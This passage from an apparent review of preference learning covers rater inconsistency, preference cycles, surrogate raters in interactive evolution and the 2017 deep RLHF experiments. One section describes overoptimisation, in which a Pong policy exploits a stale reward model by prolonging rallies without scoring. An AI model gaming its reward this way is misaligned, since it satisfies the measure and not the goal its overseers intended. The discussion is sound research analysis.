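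Ties cause a subtler problem because "neither" can mean that the candidates are equal, that the user can't decide, or that the user doesn't care. The program treats every case as equality. Say the user prefers A to B and C to A, and can't decide between B and C. The program copies B's loss to C, so A beats C, which contradicts the user's choice of C over A. All three candidates are now in cycles, although the user's two definite answers are consistent.

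### Tuning a speech synthesiser

The more realistic test used a program that reads text aloud by joining short pieces of recorded speech. The program chooses the pieces by adding up several penalties, such as one for an audible join, and someone has to decide how much weight each penalty gets. In *Perception-guided and phonetic clustering weight tuning based on diphone pairs*, Alias, Llora and colleagues (2004) had listeners guide the weights through ordinary interactive evolution.

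The researchers later checked the logs of these sessions for cycles. Only one of the fifteen runs was consistent at the end, and an expert had guided it. On average, users contradicted themselves 2.83 times per run, first at around the 14th comparison. Novices, experienced users and experts all had trouble staying consistent.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with the active method and the same four Catalan phrases. Thirteen of the fifteen runs ended without a cycle, and users made about half as many judgements as before. When users contradicted themselves, their scores tended to recover afterwards.

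*Efficient interactive weight tuning for tts synthesis* (Alías, Llorà and colleagues, 2006) attributes the lower fatigue to better consistency and reports that the resulting speech sounded more natural than speech tuned by earlier methods. *Efficient and reliable perceptual weight tuning for unit-selection text-to-speech synthesis* (Alías, Formiga and Llorá, 2011) repeats the finding about naturalness, but only as a proof of concept on a small collection of recordings. Listeners can't tune weights for every sound separately, so the program first has to group similar sounds.

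The early contradictions are more likely to come from comparing very similar candidates than from fatigue. The University of Illinois' *Active Interactive Genetic Algorithms*, a short summary of the invention, notes that such comparisons can lead to frustration and inconsistent answers. The patent suggests treating a cycle as a possible sign that the user is tired, but at ten seconds per comparison, the 14th comparison comes less than three minutes into a session, when few people would be exhausted.

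### Would fewer questions be enough?

The active method halved the number of questions, and fewer questions would produce fewer cycles even if users were no more careful. A single knockout among eight candidates can't reveal a contradiction, because its seven comparisons are just enough to connect all eight. A cycle needs a further comparison between two candidates that earlier answers already connect.

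After the first knockout, each round of the patent's procedure adds as many new candidates as comparisons. If every comparison paired a new candidate with an old one, the graph would still contain no loops, however the user answered. Two of the active runs ended with cycles, so some of the actual pairings must have closed loops. Even so, continually adding new candidates gives users fewer chances to contradict themselves.

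A rough calculation suggests that shorter sessions alone could account for most of the improvement. The ordinary runs averaged 2.83 contradictions. If these occurred at random, about one run in seventeen would have none (e^−2.83, or 6%), close to the one in fifteen observed. A three-way cycle needs three comparisons among the same three candidates, so if comparisons are spread at random over a fixed set of candidates, halving their number leaves only an eighth as many complete triangles. The average would then fall to 0.35, and ten or eleven of fifteen runs should be free of contradictions, compared with thirteen under the active method. If contradictions instead arrived at a steady rate, halving the questions would only halve the average to about 1.4, and about four of fifteen runs should be free of them.

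The stopping rule also helped, because the researchers ended the active sessions when ties and cycles started to increase, usually around the third generation, so cycles had little time to build up. The recovery in users' scores is also hard to interpret. Later sensible answers don't remove a cycle. New candidates outside the cycle raise the score, because it is a proportion, but only deleting a judgement can bring it back to 1. A recovery to full consistency may therefore be due more to the program's deletions than to the user's care.

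A fairer comparison would cut the ordinary sessions' logs to the same length, score both sets without deletions, and account for which pairs the users saw. *Analyzing Active Interactive Genetic Algorithms using Visual Analytics* (2006) describes a version that replaced the knockout with a more gradual way of choosing pairs, and reports that this revealed properties with a large effect on performance.

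This weakens the claim that the surrogate makes people more consistent, but asking fewer questions still saves the user's time, whether or not it reduces the number of cycles.

### Consistent users with a bias

A user can avoid contradictions and still give poor ratings. Someone who always picks the louder of two clips will get a perfect consistency score of 1, because loudness puts all the clips in a single order and their choices never form a cycle. The surrogate will learn to predict loudness, and the search will produce louder speech that may sound no more natural.

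The check is better at catching people who answer at random, but it needs enough overlapping comparisons. Comparing three candidates in every pairing can produce eight patterns of answers, and only two are cycles, so a person clicking at random looks consistent on any one set of three 75% of the time.

Two consistent users may also want different things. Formiga and Alías (2007), in *Extracting user preferences by GTM for aiGA weight tuning in unit selection*, found that listeners who were each consistent ended up with different weights for the speech program, which meant running a second listening test to decide whose weights to use. Formiga and Alías used a statistical method that arranges complex data on a simple map, and reported that it captured the users' preferences well enough to make the second test unnecessary.

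The same researchers later introduced other indicators of a reliable session in *Evolutionary process indicators for active IGAs applied to weight tuning* (Formiga, Alías and Llorà, 2010). According to La Salle-URL's *New thesis dissertation in speech synthesis* (2011), Formiga's doctoral thesis measured how ambiguous a search was, whether a user had settled on an answer, and how far different users agreed. Comparing users can reveal disagreement that no check on a single user could detect, but not a bias that they all share.

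### Cycles that aren't mistakes

Some cycles occur by chance even though the rater's underlying preferences are consistent. In the earlier Bradley–Terry example, a rater prefers A to B 73% of the time, B to C 73% of the time, and C to A 12% of the time. The probability of all three choices occurring together is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so about one in eight sets of three comparisons contains a cycle. To distinguish chance cycles from a real cyclic preference, a researcher has to repeat each comparison many times and check whether the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A more than half the time each.

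People's preferences sometimes form a cycle. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky published experiments with a series of gambles in which each step offered a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning it. Some participants regularly chose the larger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, because the difference in the odds was hard to notice. When they compared the two ends of the series, the difference was obvious, and they chose the better odds. Their choices formed a cycle even though they had a sensible reason for each one.

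Something similar could happen with chatbot answers. Suppose each answer in a series is slightly friendlier and slightly less accurate than the one before. A rater who overlooks small losses of accuracy will prefer each answer to the one before it, but will also prefer the first answer to the last, because the last is plainly wrong.

Deleting a judgement from a real cycle removes an accurate record of what the person prefers. The choice of which judgement to delete also depends on the order of the questions, so two people with identical preferences could end up with different surrogates. In the chatbot example, the comparison between the two ends is the most useful because it exposes the loss of accuracy. If the rater made that comparison first, a rule that deletes the oldest answer would remove it.

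### Cycles from pooling people

A group can have a preference cycle even when every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose three raters rank three answers as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and together the majorities form what political theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Such a cycle can arise whenever engineers fit a reward model to pooled ratings.

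Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. Scores can't represent a cycle for the reason already noted for the Bradley–Terry model. The answer with the highest score can't lose to any other, but in a cycle every answer loses to at least one, so more ratings or a larger reward model won't help.

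They also proved that, with at least three raters, cycles become almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. Their proof covers a family of random rankings, including the simplest case, in which each rater is equally likely to hold any ranking. In that case, three raters can rank three answers in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely ways, and 12 of these, or one in eighteen, produce a cycle. Thirty answers can be split into ten separate groups of three, so the chance that at least one group contains a cycle is 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. With 300 answers and 100 groups, it is 99.7%. These figures are minimums because they ignore cycles that cross between groups.

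A chatbot can produce a huge number of answers to one prompt, so the condition about numbers is easy to meet. The assumption of random rankings is more doubtful. Liu and colleagues allow some rankings to be more likely than others, but real raters agree on a great deal. Almost everyone, for example, prefers a correct sum to a wrong one. The theorem also covers only whether any cycle exists, and a single cycle among thousands of answers does little harm. Even within a three-way cycle, a reward model can get two of the three majorities right. In practice, how often raters' preferences form cycles and how strong the majorities in those cycles are matter more than whether a cycle exists.

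A cycle does more damage when training optimises the policy heavily. If answers A, B and C form a cycle, a reward model has to put one of them first or score them equally. If A scores even slightly higher, perhaps because of a few extra ratings, a fully optimised policy could give answer A every time, although two of the three raters prefer C to A.

### Models that allow cycles

One way around the theorem is to predict the result of comparing each pair of answers instead of scoring each answer separately. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, does this and then trains two policies to compete at producing the answer raters would prefer. In an evenly balanced cycle of three answers, the best strategy is to choose each one a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors.

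Liu and colleagues proved that, when nothing else restrains the training, this method gives varied answers exactly when no single answer beats every other by a majority. Under their assumptions, such a winner is rare. With three raters, its probability roughly halves each time the number of answers quadruples. Variety helps most with questions of opinion, where always giving the same answer would exclude minority views, and is less desirable when a question has one correct answer.

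Predicting every pairing separately takes a lot of computation, because 100 answers make 4,950 pairs. The General Preference Model, a recent alternative, takes less because it gives each answer coordinates and calculates each result from the coordinates of the two answers. The simplest version places every answer on a circle. An answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind. The gap in strength between two answers is the sine of the angle between them.

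If A, B and C are a third of a turn apart, each beats the next by sin 120°, or 0.87. The formula used in Bradley–Terry converts that margin to a 70% chance of A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The model can therefore reproduce the cycle that a single score could not.

The circle cannot, however, represent a fourth answer, D, that is better than all three. A, B and C would all have to lie within the half-turn ahead of D, but they are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that adding coordinates solves this problem for some cycles, but that any fixed number of coordinates leaves other cycles for which no such D can exist. A model designed to represent cycles may therefore fail to represent an answer that everyone likes best.

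Their solution is to add the two kinds of model together:

gap between A and B = (A's score − B's score) + cyclic part.

The first part is the ordinary Bradley–Terry gap, and the second comes from the coordinates. If D's score is 2 points higher than the others' and the cyclic part cannot exceed 1, D leads every rival by at least 1 point and wins at least 73% of the time. A, B and C have equal scores, so comparisons between them depend only on the cyclic part. The model still processes each answer only once.

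In tests with Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, the combined model improved on the earlier ones by 1.23% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Huang and colleagues found that it did especially well on the benchmark's questions about ties. But ties aren't cycles, and a more flexible model might handle ties better even if raters' preferences contained no cycles. Their clearest evidence on cycles comes from synthetic data that mixed ordered and cyclic preferences, where the combined model learned faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model. Those results show that the model can learn a cycle that is present in its data, but not how many of the cycles in real ratings are more than noise.

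## Predicting a designer's scores, and failing on new users

The active interactive genetic algorithm starts every session with no information about its user. If people judged designs similarly, engineers could avoid that slow start by training a surrogate on earlier users and using it for the next user. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, tested two ways of predicting users' scores for the design of a micromachine, a microscopic mass that vibrates at a chosen frequency. Stiffness and area are measurable, but designers also draw on experience to judge a layout. In an earlier tool from the same group, which Kamalian, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Reduced Human Fatigue Interactive Evolutionary Computation for Micromachine Design*, the designer supervised an ordinary genetic algorithm and scored its designs only at intervals.

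The first predictor was a fuzzy system of four rules. A fuzzy rule is an if–then statement whose condition can be partly true. For example, a design might count as 70% compact under a rule that gives compact designs a high score. The four rules predicted the user's score 77% of the time on average, which Kamalian and colleagues equate to a 51% cut in human effort.

The saving is smaller than the accuracy, probably because a correct prediction still takes some effort to check. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation with Evaluation Characteristics of Multi-IEC Users* (Henmi, Iwashita and Takagi, 2006) describes an arrangement in which the program displays its predicted score with each design and the user enters a score only to correct it. The two figures would be consistent if confirming a prediction took about a third of the effort of scoring from scratch, since 0.77 × (1 − 0.34) is 0.51. However,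 a tired user may accept a displayed score that they would not have given unprompted, which makes the predictor look more accurate than it is.

The second approach was to train four standard classifiers on users' scores:

- k-nearest neighbours, which goes by the scores of the most similar designs;
- a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the design;
- a boosted decision tree, which combines many trees, each concentrating on the errors of the ones before;
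- a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between designs with different scores.

All four did well in validation but worse on the test users' scores. Kamalian and colleagues attribute this to the great diversity in how people scored.

### Why validation can miss the problem

Validation usually means hiding some of the ratings, training on the rest, and checking the predictions against the hidden ones. If each person supplied many ratings, the hidden ones come from people the model has already learned from. Suppose three designers score 100 designs each, and all three dislike large devices. A classifier trained on 240 of the scores can predict the other 60 well by penalising size. It may be useless to a fourth designer who cares mainly about stiffness, and more scores from the first three would not reveal that preference.

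To check how well a surrogate predicts new users' ratings, the engineer trains it on everyone except one person, tests it on that person, and repeats this for each person in turn. Ordinary validation, which holds out ratings instead of people, is still the right test for a surrogate that will be used only by the people whose ratings trained it.

The four fuzzy rules may have held up better because they had little capacity to fit the habits of particular users. But 77% is hard to interpret without knowing how users' scores were distributed. If users gave 70% of designs the same score, a program that always predicted that score would be right 70% of the time.

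### How differently people score

Henmi and colleagues measured how far apart users' scores were. For two people who have scored the same designs on a scale with s levels, the distance is

distance = √(average of ((x − y) / s)²),

where x and y are their scores for a design. On a five-point scale, a distance of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of one point. Groups of ten or eleven people each scored 15 items:

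| Task | Average distance | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Micromachine designs | 0.228 | 1.1 |
| Lighting to suit a film heroine | 0.298 | 1.5 |
| Logos, for coolness | 0.352 | 1.8 |
| Logos, for desirability | 0.383 | 1.9 |

Two people who picked scores from 1 to 5 at random would differ by just under 0.4. For logos, then, one person's scores are almost no guide to another's. Of the three tasks, people agreed most on micromachines, as one would expect where expertise matters more than taste. Even there, their scores typically differed by more than a point, which is too much for a classifier to predict a new user's exact score.

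Henmi and colleagues proposed borrowing a model only from earlier users who seem similar to the new one. The program stores models of ten earlier users. After the new user scores a generation of designs, it picks the stored model whose predictions are closest to those scores and uses it to screen 200 further candidates. It chooses again every generation until it has learned a model of the new user. Each round of scores therefore tests the stored models on the new user, which ordinary validation does not do.

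In simulations, borrowed models sped up the search when the users were similar and could slow it down when they were not. Henmi and colleagues compared the simulated distances with the measured ones and concluded that borrowing should help with micromachines and lighting but not with logos. But they didn't test borrowing with real users, and the simulated users all judged one kind of artificial problem, so the cut-off between helpful and harmful borrowing is only a rough guide.

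### A neural network that judged jazz

The case for a surrogate is stronger in music, because a listener can't take in twenty melodies at a glance. GenJam, a program by the computer scientist and trumpeter John Biles, evolves jazz solos from 64 one-bar melodies and 48 four-bar phrases built from them. A human mentor listens and types "g" for good or "b" for bad. Each "g" adds one point to the scores of both the bar and the phrase that the mentor is judging, and each "b" subtracts one.

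Biles, Anderson and Loggi (1996), in *Neural network fitness functions for a musical IGA*, tried to replace the mentor with a neural network trained on scores from mentors' sessions. They used cascade correlation, a method that starts with a very small network and adds units during training. The attempt failed, and the paper closes by discussing why and what might work instead.

In *Life with GenJam*, Biles describes mentor behavior that would make the scores hard for any network to learn. Some mentors typed a letter on every beat, some once a bar, and some only once every several bars. Others tapped constantly and rapidly, out of rhythm with the music. Two mentors who liked a phrase equally could therefore give it very different totals. This did little harm to the genetic algorithm, which draws four candidates at a time and breeds from the best two. Biles notes that the scores only have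 to differ in the right direction, whether by one point or by 30. A network trained to predict the totals also has to get the size of that difference right.

It was also uncertain which notes a keypress referred to. GenJam allows for reaction time by crediting a keypress to the bar playing two beats earlier. Biles chose this delay by hiding snatches of familiar tunes among random bars and asking mentors to press "g" when they recognised one. At 120 beats a minute, two beats is one second, so a mentor who reacts slowly can rate the wrong bar. Biles also tried capital letters for rating phrases and lowercase letters for rating bars, but mentors couldn't decide quickly enough which they were judging, so a complaint about a whole phrase also counts against one of its bars, however good that bar is.

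The same bar can also sound different from one performance to the next, because GenJam chooses the bar's pitches to fit the chord the band is playing. A network given only the stored bar receives no information about which version the mentor heard.

Mentors with very different habits still tended to report that successive generations improved. Ratings can evidently be good enough to guide a search but too noisy to train a model to replace the rater.

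GP-Music, another music program, had similar trouble with simpler material. Johanson's *GP Music System Page* describes the 1997 program, which evolves short melodies. People either scored the melodies from 1 to 100 or compared them in pairs, and neural networks learned from the results. Biles (2004) says in *Evolutionary Music Tutorial* that the version trained on scores "worked less badly", although the melodies had no real rhythm and every note was the same length.

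### Correcting for a moving scale

A single user's scale also shifts during a session, so a design scored 5 in the first generation may be worse than one scored 1 in the tenth. A surrogate trained on all the past scores would then learn to rank the two designs in the opposite order from the user.

Wang, Wang and Takagi (2006), in *User Fatigue Reduction by an Absolute Rating Data-trained Predictor in IEC*, tackled this by carrying a few designs over from one generation to the next and having the user score them again. The designs themselves haven't changed, so the program attributes any change in their scores to the user's scale:

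corrected score = new score − average change in the carried-over designs' scores.

*New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue* (Takagi, 2008) gives the simplest case. If a design carried over from the previous generation drops from 3 to 2, the other designs have probably improved, so the program adds one point to every score in the new generation. If two designs carry over and drop from 3 to 2 and from 5 to 3, the average drop is 1.5, so a new design that the user scores 4 gets 5.5, which is above the top of the original scale.

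The correction depends on the few designs that carry over, so a careless score for one of them shifts the scores of the whole generation. Takagi warns that such errors accumulate. Suppose each score has a random error of half a point, three different designs carry over each time, and the errors are independent. One correction then has an error of about 0.4 points (0.5 × √(2/3)), which grows to about 1.2 after nine corrections. Carrying over more designs would reduce the error, but Wang and colleagues settled on three after finding that the search did worse with six to ten repeats in a population of 20 than with two to five, probably because repeats leave less room for new designs.

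The correction also adds a constant to the scores without rescaling them. As a search closes in on what the user wants, the designs become more alike, and the user may spread the same five scores over smaller differences. Suppose quality ranges from 0 to 100 in the first generation and from 80 to 100 in a later one. One point then covers about 20 units of quality in the first generation but only 4 in the later one. Adding a constant to the later scores would still leave the differences between them looking five times too large compared with those in the first generation.

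In simulations on seven standard test functions, the search was fastest with a surrogate trained on corrected scores, slower with one trained on raw scores, and slowest with no surrogate. The simulated users scored each generation relative to its best and worst members, so the simulations had the problem that the correction was meant to fix.

The human test was less direct. Five women searched 1,486 fashion images for ones that looked "light", "heavy" or "energetic", using one system with the corrected surrogate and one without a surrogate. Six other women then judged the results. With 30 comparisons per word, one system won 22, 25 and 24, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it was the one with the surrogate. By their definitions, taken literally, those wins belong to the other system, but this is probably a slip, since four of the five searchers also found the surrogate system more satisfying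 and less tiring. The statistical test treats the 30 comparisons for each word as independent, although they come from only five pairs of searches. The experiment also didn't include a surrogate trained on raw scores, so it can't show whether the correction itself helped people.

### Predicting choices instead of scores

An engineer can avoid the moving scale by asking only which designs the user prefers. *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models* (Hornby and Bongard, 2012) describes a system that does this, called The Approximate User. The user sees a grid of designs and selects the best ones. The program records that each selected design beats each rejected one, trains a surrogate on these results, and uses the surrogate to evolve the next grid. When the grid holds 15 designs, the program evolves a hidden population of 75 for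 25 generations between screens.

Hornby and Bongard compared two surrogates. The first, the comparator, takes the features of two designs and predicts which one the user would prefer. The second predicts a score for each design, as the earlier systems did. The user gives no scores, so the program creates them by sorting the designs into layers and giving each layer its own score. It puts every design that nothing has beaten in the top layer, removes those designs, puts the ones that are now unbeaten in the next layer, and so on.

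The comparator gets more training examples than the score predictor because the program assumes that preferences are transitive and, like the active interactive genetic algorithm, counts indirect wins as well as direct ones. Suppose each screen shows four designs and the user picks one, which then appears on the next screen with three new ones. The first choice gives three pairs of winner and loser. If the user picks a new design on the second screen, that choice gives three more pairs directly and another three by transitivity, since the new winner also beats the designs that lost on the first screen. If a new design wins each time, the comparator has 18 pairs to learn from after three choices, while the score predictor has only ten designs. After ten choices, the comparator has 165 pairs and the score predictor has 31 designs.

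However, the inferred pairs contain no new information from the user. If the user picked the second winner by mistake, the three results inferred from that choice may be wrong too. If a person's preferences really form a cycle, the assumption of transitivity is false.

To test the surrogates, Hornby and Bongard used a simulated user whose goal was to turn four connected lines into a square. It scored each drawing on whether the ends met, the sides were equal and the angles were right angles, and then picked the best drawing along with up to two close rivals. Each method had 250 attempts. The table shows how often the attempts reached a given closeness to a perfect square, and the average number of rounds of selection this took:

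| Closeness | No surrogate | Score predictor | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90%, 32 rounds | 88%, 31 rounds | 97%, 16 rounds |
| 95% | 44%, 63 rounds | 70%, 43 rounds | 96%, 23 rounds |
| 99% | 3%, 69 rounds | 46%, 46 rounds | 84%, 25 rounds |

Hornby and Bongard summarise the gain as up to 2.7 times faster and 15 times more reliable. The reliability figure is so high because it requires a near-perfect 99%, which the search without a surrogate reached only seven times in 250, so almost any improvement looks large. For a user content with 80%, the score predictor gave almost no benefit, while the comparator still halved the number of rounds. On an easier task, drawing an equilateral triangle, the search without a surrogate reached 99% in 70% of attempts and the comparator in all of them.

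The experiment used a simulated user that never tired, changed its mind or contradicted itself. A real user would have had to look at 15 drawings in each of about 25 rounds. The surrogates also received the relative lengths of the lines and the angles between them, which are close to what the simulated user was judging. Hornby and Bongard point out that the two sets of features were not identical, but nobody can supply such a list for music or logos. The experiment also doesn't test whether a surrogate works for new users, where the micromachine classifiers failed, because the program learned from and served the same user.

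### Showing only a few candidates

A simpler approach needs no training. In the OneMax experiments in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, by Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, the program keeps 100 candidates and shows nine to the user, who picks a favourite. It then scores all 100 by their similarity to that favourite. No candidate can score higher than the favourite, but recombination keeps producing new candidates, and the user may prefer one of those next time.

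With a simulated user, 20 picks did as well as 200 individual ratings in a standard search. The user gives a tenth as many answers but looks at almost as many candidates, because looking at nine candidates 20 times means looking at 180. The better reason to use the method is that the search can run for several generations between picks. With 20 picks in both cases, the winning string averaged 70 ones out of 100 when the program showed its nine best candidates every generation, and 76 when it showed them every fifth generation.

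Quiroz and colleagues also made the simulated user's judgement imperfect by adding a random error to the number of ones it saw in each string. When the program asked the user to pick every fifth generation, an error with a standard deviation of 2 cut the result from 76 to 67 if the program displayed its nine best candidates, but only from 77 to 72 if it displayed nine at random. The nine best tend to resemble the user's last favourite, so after a bad pick the user sees mostly similar candidates, whereas a random sample offers different ones that can correct the mistake. With a standard deviation of 5, every version ended up between about 60 and 65, not far above the 50 expected of random strings.

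### When the surrogate should take over

Programs that train a surrogate have to switch to it after it has learned enough but before the user is exhausted. Gong, Yao and Yuan (2009), in *Interactive Genetic Algorithms with Individual Fitness not Assigned by Human*, warn that a poor surrogate may cause the search to treat unsatisfactory designs as satisfactory.

The developers of a program for designing dresses proposed rules based on two measurements. The first is the surrogate's average error on designs that the user has also scored. The second is an estimate of fatigue, which rises with the number of generations, the time spent scoring, the share of designs the user has to score, and how alike the designs are. The session then has up to three phases:

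1. The user scores everything, and the surrogate learns.
2. Once the surrogate is accurate enough, the two share the work.
3. Once estimated fatigue passes a threshold, the surrogate scores everything and stops learning, because a tired user's scores may no longer reflect their preferences.

In the second phase, the surrogate's share of the designs is

share = e^(−(error / top score) × (threshold − fatigue)).

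With a threshold of 0.8, a fresh user and an error equal to a quarter of the top score, the surrogate's share is e^(−0.2), or 82%. Even with an error as large as the top score, its share would be 45%. The formula therefore gives little protection against a bad surrogate, and that protection depends almost entirely on how strict the accuracy test is at the start of the phase.

The developers also found that users had to rate fewer designs when the surrogate scored the designs closest to ones they had already rated. In a test with 16 people in four groups, the average number of human ratings fell from 112 with random selection to between 76 and 92.

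Thirty people then used the program to look for a pink summer dress. They scored 248 designs on average without a surrogate and 55 with the three-phase rules. When the surrogate instead scored a fixed share of the designs once introduced, people scored 104 designs if that share was half and 88 if it was all of them. But the program estimates fatigue from workload and time without checking whether the user's scores have become less consistent, so it can stop collecting scores from a careful user too soon or keep using scores from a careless one. A high fatigue estimate alone can also start the third phase, so a surrogate that never became accurate can end up scoring every design, with no new human scores to correct it.

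## Teaching simulated robots and game players from a few thousand comparisons

A policy learning a video game may need a reward at each of 50 million steps, while a surrogate that helps someone find a summer dress has to score only a few hundred designs. The policy's behavior also changes as it learns, so the reward model continually has to score situations that no rater has judged. Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that a few thousand comparisons could still be enough. Earlier work had learned rewards from people's preferences, but mostly for simpler tasks with hand-picked features. The 2017 system used deep neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, and chatbot developers later adopted the same basic design.

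### The training loop

Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator and learns from the reward model's scores.
2. The program picks pairs of short clips of the policy's behavior. A person chooses the better clip or answers "tie" or "can't tell".
3. The program refits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model scores every step of a clip, and the clip's score is the total. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two clips' totals into P, the probability that a person prefers the first clip. The loss for one comparison is the usual negative log, extended to cover ties:

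loss = −(m ln P + (1 − m) ln(1 − P)),

where m is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second, and ½ if they called a tie. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell". Because the total is a sum over steps, the policy gets a reward at every step even though nobody rated a single one.

To build in their 10% allowance for random answers, Christiano and colleagues replaced P with

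adjusted P = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × 0.5.

The adjusted probability can't exceed 0.95, however far ahead one clip is. If a clip leads by 10 points and the rater picks the other one by mistake, the loss under the plain formula is 10, which pushes training hard to shrink the gap. With the allowance for random answers, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3, and widening the gap further adds almost nothing to it, so a single mistake has limited influence. Since a random answer is right half the time, the allowance corresponds to an error rate of 5%.

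### What a few hours of judgement achieved

| Task | Human comparisons | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 each | Mostly contractors |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Contractors |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900 | The researchers |
| Running on one leg | 800 | The researchers |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | The researchers |

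The contractors spent between 30 minutes and five hours on each task, and the backflip took less than an hour. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 steps, or about half a percent of the policy's experience. Five hours of work at the US minimum wage cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25, so reducing the number of comparisons much further would have saved little.

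The standard robot tasks and games have their own scoring formulas. The researchers hid these formulas from the policy, even blacking out the score on the game screens, and used them only to measure what it had learned. On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the real formula. The Atari results were less consistent, though the policy learned a good deal in most games.

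To see how much human error mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained policies with a synthetic rater, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true score. On the robot tasks, human comparisons usually ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to just as efficient. In most Atari games, human comparisons worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, often matching the results from 40% fewer synthetic comparisons. The researchers suggested three reasons: contractors made mistakes, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and they worked at uneven rates, which bunched their answers in a few stages of the game. The policy trained on human ratings never cleared the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

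These comparisons are rough, because each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results average three or five runs. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), measured mistake rates of 5–10% among its raters. Simulated mistakes at those rates had little effect on performance in most games but seriously reduced it in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

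Human ratings sometimes worked better for training than synthetic ones. In the driving game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, so the policy got some guidance before it had passed one. Contractors judging a four-legged robot followed an instruction to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which proved more useful than the bonus for standing in the original reward formula.

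The instructions largely determined how contractors made their comparisons. Contractors judging the one-legged robot had to compare how far its centre moved to the right, and use its height only to break ties. Atari contractors had to play the game for five minutes first. Instructions like these help raters agree, but they also mean that the robot and Atari experiments mostly tested whether people could pass on a goal that somebody had already written down. The backflip experiment is closer to the intended use because the task had no ready-made formula, but the researchers did the rating themselves.

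### Why the reward model has to keep learning

Christiano and colleagues also used the synthetic rater to test the system with parts removed one at a time. In Pong, collecting all the comparisons at the start of training sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely.

Noisy ratings can't explain this, because the synthetic rater made no errors. The early clips came from a policy that played badly, and the reward model learned only part of the true reward from them. As the policy improved, it reached situations unlike those clips, where the reward model's scores were unreliable, and training reinforced behaviour that the model scored too highly. This is an early case of overoptimisation. Fresh comparisons help because the rater eventually sees the endless rally next to a clip in which a player scores.

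The full system therefore spread its questions over the whole run. For the robots, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy, and the rate of questions fell to half its initial level after two million steps and to a quarter after six million. In Atari, the reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 answers, so that old clips wouldn't outweigh new ones. The exact timing seems to matter less than continuing to ask. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared schedules that asked more questions early, more questions late, or the same number throughout, and found that varying the rate brought no big gain in most tasks.

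Two other tests varied the form of the feedback. Fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to exact scores on the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varies widely, but neither was consistently better in Atari. The reward model also learned far more per judgement from clips than from single frames. Raters needed a moment to understand even a very short clip, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which this didn't take up most of the rating time.

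### Choosing which clips to compare

A person's answer adds little if the reward model can already predict it. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the ones on which the three models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, however, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

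One possible reason is that disagreement can pick out near-ties. Suppose one model gives clip A a 49% chance of winning and another gives it 51%. They name different winners, but both predict a coin toss, so the rater's answer says almost nothing about which model is better. If the models instead say 10% and 90%, the answer is strong evidence against one of them. A measure called information gain captures the difference:

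information gain = uncertainty of the average prediction − average uncertainty of each prediction.

The first pair has a gain of 0.0003 bits and the second a gain of 0.53 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, tested choosing pairs by information gain on 12 control tasks, with synthetic raters who were wrong 5–15% of the time. This clearly helped an ensemble of reward models and helped two other methods less. With real crowdsourced labels, it was no better than choosing pairs at random for any method, and none of the methods predicted people's choices well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which their single-annotator method can't represent. Even with synthetic raters, the reward models that predicted preferences better didn't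 produce noticeably better policies.

Choosing harder questions can also make raters less accurate. In *DAPPER* (2025), people called about 60% of the most similar pairs of robot movements indistinguishable. When they expressed a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time, rising to 100% for clearly different pairs. *CLARIFY* (2025) describes a method for finding pairs people can tell apart, and its human raters judged those pairs more accurately. But the reward model may already be able to predict the answers for the clearest pairs.

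Near-ties are less of a problem if raters can say that two clips are equal. On a four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues found that choosing uncertain pairs beat random choice even though more of those pairs were ties. A tie trains the reward model to give both clips the same score, whereas a forced choice makes one the winner at random. Researchers have similar doubts about selecting comparisons for language models, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests whether informative comparisons have any consistent advantage over random ones.

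### Simulated raters with human faults

Most robotics research on preferences still replaces people with a program that knows the true reward, because human labels cost too much, as *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes. A program that never errs makes a method look better than it would with people. B-Pref is a set of standard tests that addresses this by giving simulated raters specific faults:

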